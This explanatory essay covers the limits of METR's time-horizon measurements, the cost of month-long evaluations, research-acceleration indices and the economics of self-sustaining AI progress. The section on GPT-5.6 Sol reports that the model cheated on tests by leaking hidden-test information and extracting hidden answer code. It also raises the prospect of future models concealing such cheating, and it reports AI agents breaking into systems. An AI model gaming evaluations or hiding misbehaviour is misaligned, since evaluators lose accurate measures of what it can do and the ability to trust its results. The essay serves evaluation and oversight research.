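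Human working time may not be a good guide to which parts of a job an AI can do. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with real prices, which should reflect the hours an engineer needs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR cites this as a case where the time-horizon method doesn't apply, and its researcher didn't know why.

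The alternative is to test the job directly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. A high score on benchmarks is therefore not enough to show that an AI can replace staff.

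Accounts from OpenAI's staff fit that result. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, researchers in post-training and safety said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pre-training said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

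### Three horizons for one model

Even when a level specifies a task length and a success rate, evaluators may be unable to tell whether a model has reached it. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

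| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Compared with one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 doublings short |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 doublings short |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | at least 0.7 doublings past |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the recent pace. Anyone using METR's month as a warning level would have had to decide how to treat cheating before knowing whether Sol had crossed it.

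Counting every run in which the model cheated as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with days of work when it only found a shortcut. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is nearly six work-years.

METR's standard method is the best default for measuring how much useful work an AI can do, but a developer shouldn't be much reassured by the 11.3-hour figure. Finding a flaw in a test takes skill, and the same skill could help an AI get around the controls on it. METR also notes that how much a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so two evaluators could get different horizons for the same model if they give it different instructions.

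Better behaviour on the tests might not solve the problem. If a later model cheats as often but hides it, evaluators will count those runs as successes, and the measured horizon will jump without any improvement in honest work. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

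### METR's judgement on automated research

METR had no reliable estimate of Sol's task horizon, but it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

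Seven months earlier, METR could base the same kind of judgement largely on a task horizon. It had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was far below any of the proposed levels. For Sol, METR had to reason from a comparison with existing models. It concluded that Sol couldn't automate AI research because existing models couldn't and Sol was only a little better.

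That argument is sound for one model, and METR was probably right about Sol, given how many ideas OpenAI's researchers still had to supply for the models that followed. But the argument gets weaker each time someone applies it to another model, because many small improvements can add up to a large one. Appealing to the trend is also a poor way to detect acceleration, because it assumes that progress has continued at roughly the usual pace.

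Outsiders also have to trust the arrangement behind the evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

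### What measuring a month would take

For Sol, METR used Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or longer, and only five take 16 hours or longer.

Five tasks are far too few. Suppose an AI's true success rate at that length is 50%, and that it either always passes or always fails a given task, which is roughly true of many of METR's tasks. Running each task six times would then give no more information than running it once, and there would be a 37.5% chance that the AI passed at most one of the five tasks or at least four. On METR's curve, with β at 0.86, a success rate of 20% would make the horizon look about five times too short, and a rate of 80% would make it look about five times too long. Results on shorter tasks reduce this error, but only if the curve keeps the same shape at lengths where there is little data.

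On the same assumptions, measuring a one-month horizon to within a factor of two either way would require about 40 tasks that each take around a month. Each would have to be work that people couldn't split up. METR's example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Task designers would also need more than automatic tests to score a month of work.

Timing people on these tasks would cost millions of dollars. In a separate study, METR assumed that skilled work costs $150 an hour, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At that rate, one month-long attempt costs about $25,000. Only about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, so getting three successful times for each of 40 tasks would take around 240 attempts, or 20 work-years and $6 million. Getting one success per task would cost about $2 million, but each task's measured length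 would depend on one person's time. People giving up early would lower the cost, and a lower success rate on harder tasks would raise it.

Evaluators would then have to pay for the AI's attempts. METR let agents in that study spend up to $10,000. If a month-long run cost that much, six runs of each task would cost $2.4 million for every new model. An AI company could easily afford this, but a non-profit that tests many companies' models might not. Recruiting people may be harder than finding the money, because few people with the right skills can spend a month on an artificial problem.

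If designing the tasks and timing people on them took six months, horizons would go through one and a half doublings in that time at the recent pace. Evaluators who want to see an AI cross the one-month level would have to start well before it gets close and include tasks longer than a month. Otherwise they could tell that it had passed the level but not by how much.

METR has started on longer tasks. Newsroom America describes those in the November 2026 update as "estimated" to take people far longer than the earlier ones. Using estimates makes a long suite of tasks practical, but the task lengths then rest on judgement, because nobody timed the work. The full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues ends with the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

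Evaluators can also avoid paying for months of human work by using records of finished projects. The Decoder reports that METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, much of it spent on ideas that failed. A month of human work would therefore produce a speed-up of about 10%, and evaluators could ask an AI to match that. METR regards the estimate as very uncertain, and one contest covers only a small part of AI research, but it includes the failed ideas that a tidy test leaves out. The AI agents METR tested on the speedrun made only small improvements.

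A better suite would still miss models that nobody runs it on. METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation and publishes a horizon only once a model is public. It warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in early September the tracker had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March but did not add it to the tracker until 8 May. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so the first AI to cross a level could be helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company had measured it.

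### Whether outsiders could see research speeding up

Thresholds based on the pace of progress don't need month-long tasks, but they need a reliable index of capability. Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR based its estimate that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast on an index Anthropic built from several tests. In his illustration, an index that used to rise by 15 points a year now rises by 30. This shows that the pace of progress has doubled only if a point means the same amount of progress throughout the scale, which is as hard to establish as whether all doublings of a horizon are equal.

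METR's published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover the full variation in its estimate across the methods it tried. According to thezvi, METR gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for its overall conclusion.

Outsiders would have had particular trouble seeing this acceleration. thezvi points out that the public models' scores could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR had access to those models only because Anthropic agreed, and its case for acceleration would have been weaker without them.

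OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. The iXBT article reports that progress on OpenAI's own version of the ECI has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 1.2 times as fast. Both companies' results may be right, because they use different indices and OpenAI's comparison period is more recent and partly overlaps with the period of faster progress. A regulator who wanted to apply one speed-up threshold to both companies would still first have to make them measure progress in the same way.

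### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Most of these levels are supposed to warn of a feedback loop in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether that loop is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They call such progress "self-sustaining acceleration".

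Lasting acceleration is a different condition from the companies' thresholds. A company could double its pace and then stay at that pace. It could also automate all of its research without lasting acceleration, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. the algorithmic progress that a given growth in research effort has sustained
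2. the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
3. the extra capability that comes from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself. Each quantity is a ratio of percentage changes. For example, a value of 2 for the third would mean that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable.

For the first quantity, the paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. The ratio is therefore 1, so developers have had to double their effort with each doubling of efficiency just to maintain the pace. For the third, the paper uses the ECI. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, or about 15%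 more effort per point.

Nobody has measured how much research effort a point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in the survey for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

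The true figure could well be lower than 9%. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and research effort includes chips for experiments as well as labour. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive multiplies the total by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

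But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. In one of the paper's estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to between 7 and 8% per point, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be growing faster than the paper assumes.

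The 9% is also an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each new point now adds more research effort than earlier points did. It is unclear from Anthropic's later reports whether the gain per point has reached 15%. By autumn, users of its best internal model estimated their gain at about twelvefold. Taken at face value, that averages at least 15% per point only if the model is no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above it. To find out how strong the loop is now, researchers would need to compare two recent models directly, preferably by assigning staff to them at random.

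In a July note for METR (2026), the two authors who work there call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI may improve the parts of research where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while the rest hardly changes and limits overall progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress would surge and then slow down. METR's horizon is based mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so it could keep rising through such a surge and pass one month even if the acceleration in progress didn't last.

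Some test results already show this unevenness. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but pass few complex debugging tests. On Anthropic's problems, Claude Mythos Preview beat researchers who had 40 hours.

METR's November findings at Anthropic are newer than the paper and link long horizons more closely with faster research. The longest reported horizon was then about a work week, a quarter of METR's one-month level, and METR attributed most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's research pace to AI. If METR is right, a large speed-up came well before the horizon reached a month. However, the findings cover one company over about a year, and its unreleased models may have had longer horizons than any published.

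The findings do not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was still adding staff and chips, and the paper's condition is about what would happen without such growth. According to thezvi, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so economists outside the company can't use it to improve the estimate.

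### Security incidents below the one-month level

AI agents caused real security incidents in 2026, including one at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, while every robust horizon measurement was still below a month.

These incidents show that an AI below the one-month level is not necessarily safe. Breaking into a computer system may take many short steps. Whether an agent tries to break in depends on its instructions and what it has learned to pursue, and a time horizon measures neither.

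They also weaken one of METR's reasons for considering horizons below 20 hours low-risk, which was that agents did much worse in practice than on tests. An agent that breaks into another organization's systems shows some competence, even though it fails to follow the rules.

The incidents don't show that a one-month horizon is too late a warning for AI research. Forecasters chose that level and the longer ones because of how AI might affect the pace of research, and a break-in doesn't speed up research or show that AI can do it without people. The incidents also don't refute METR's statement that it could not rule out catastrophe at a one-month horizon, because none of them was a catastrophe and METR never ruled out smaller harms at shorter horizons.

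At OpenAI, an incident prompted some of the extra caution that people hope a warning level will produce. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented safety and alignment work grew by 77% between January and September, and that this growth sped up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident.
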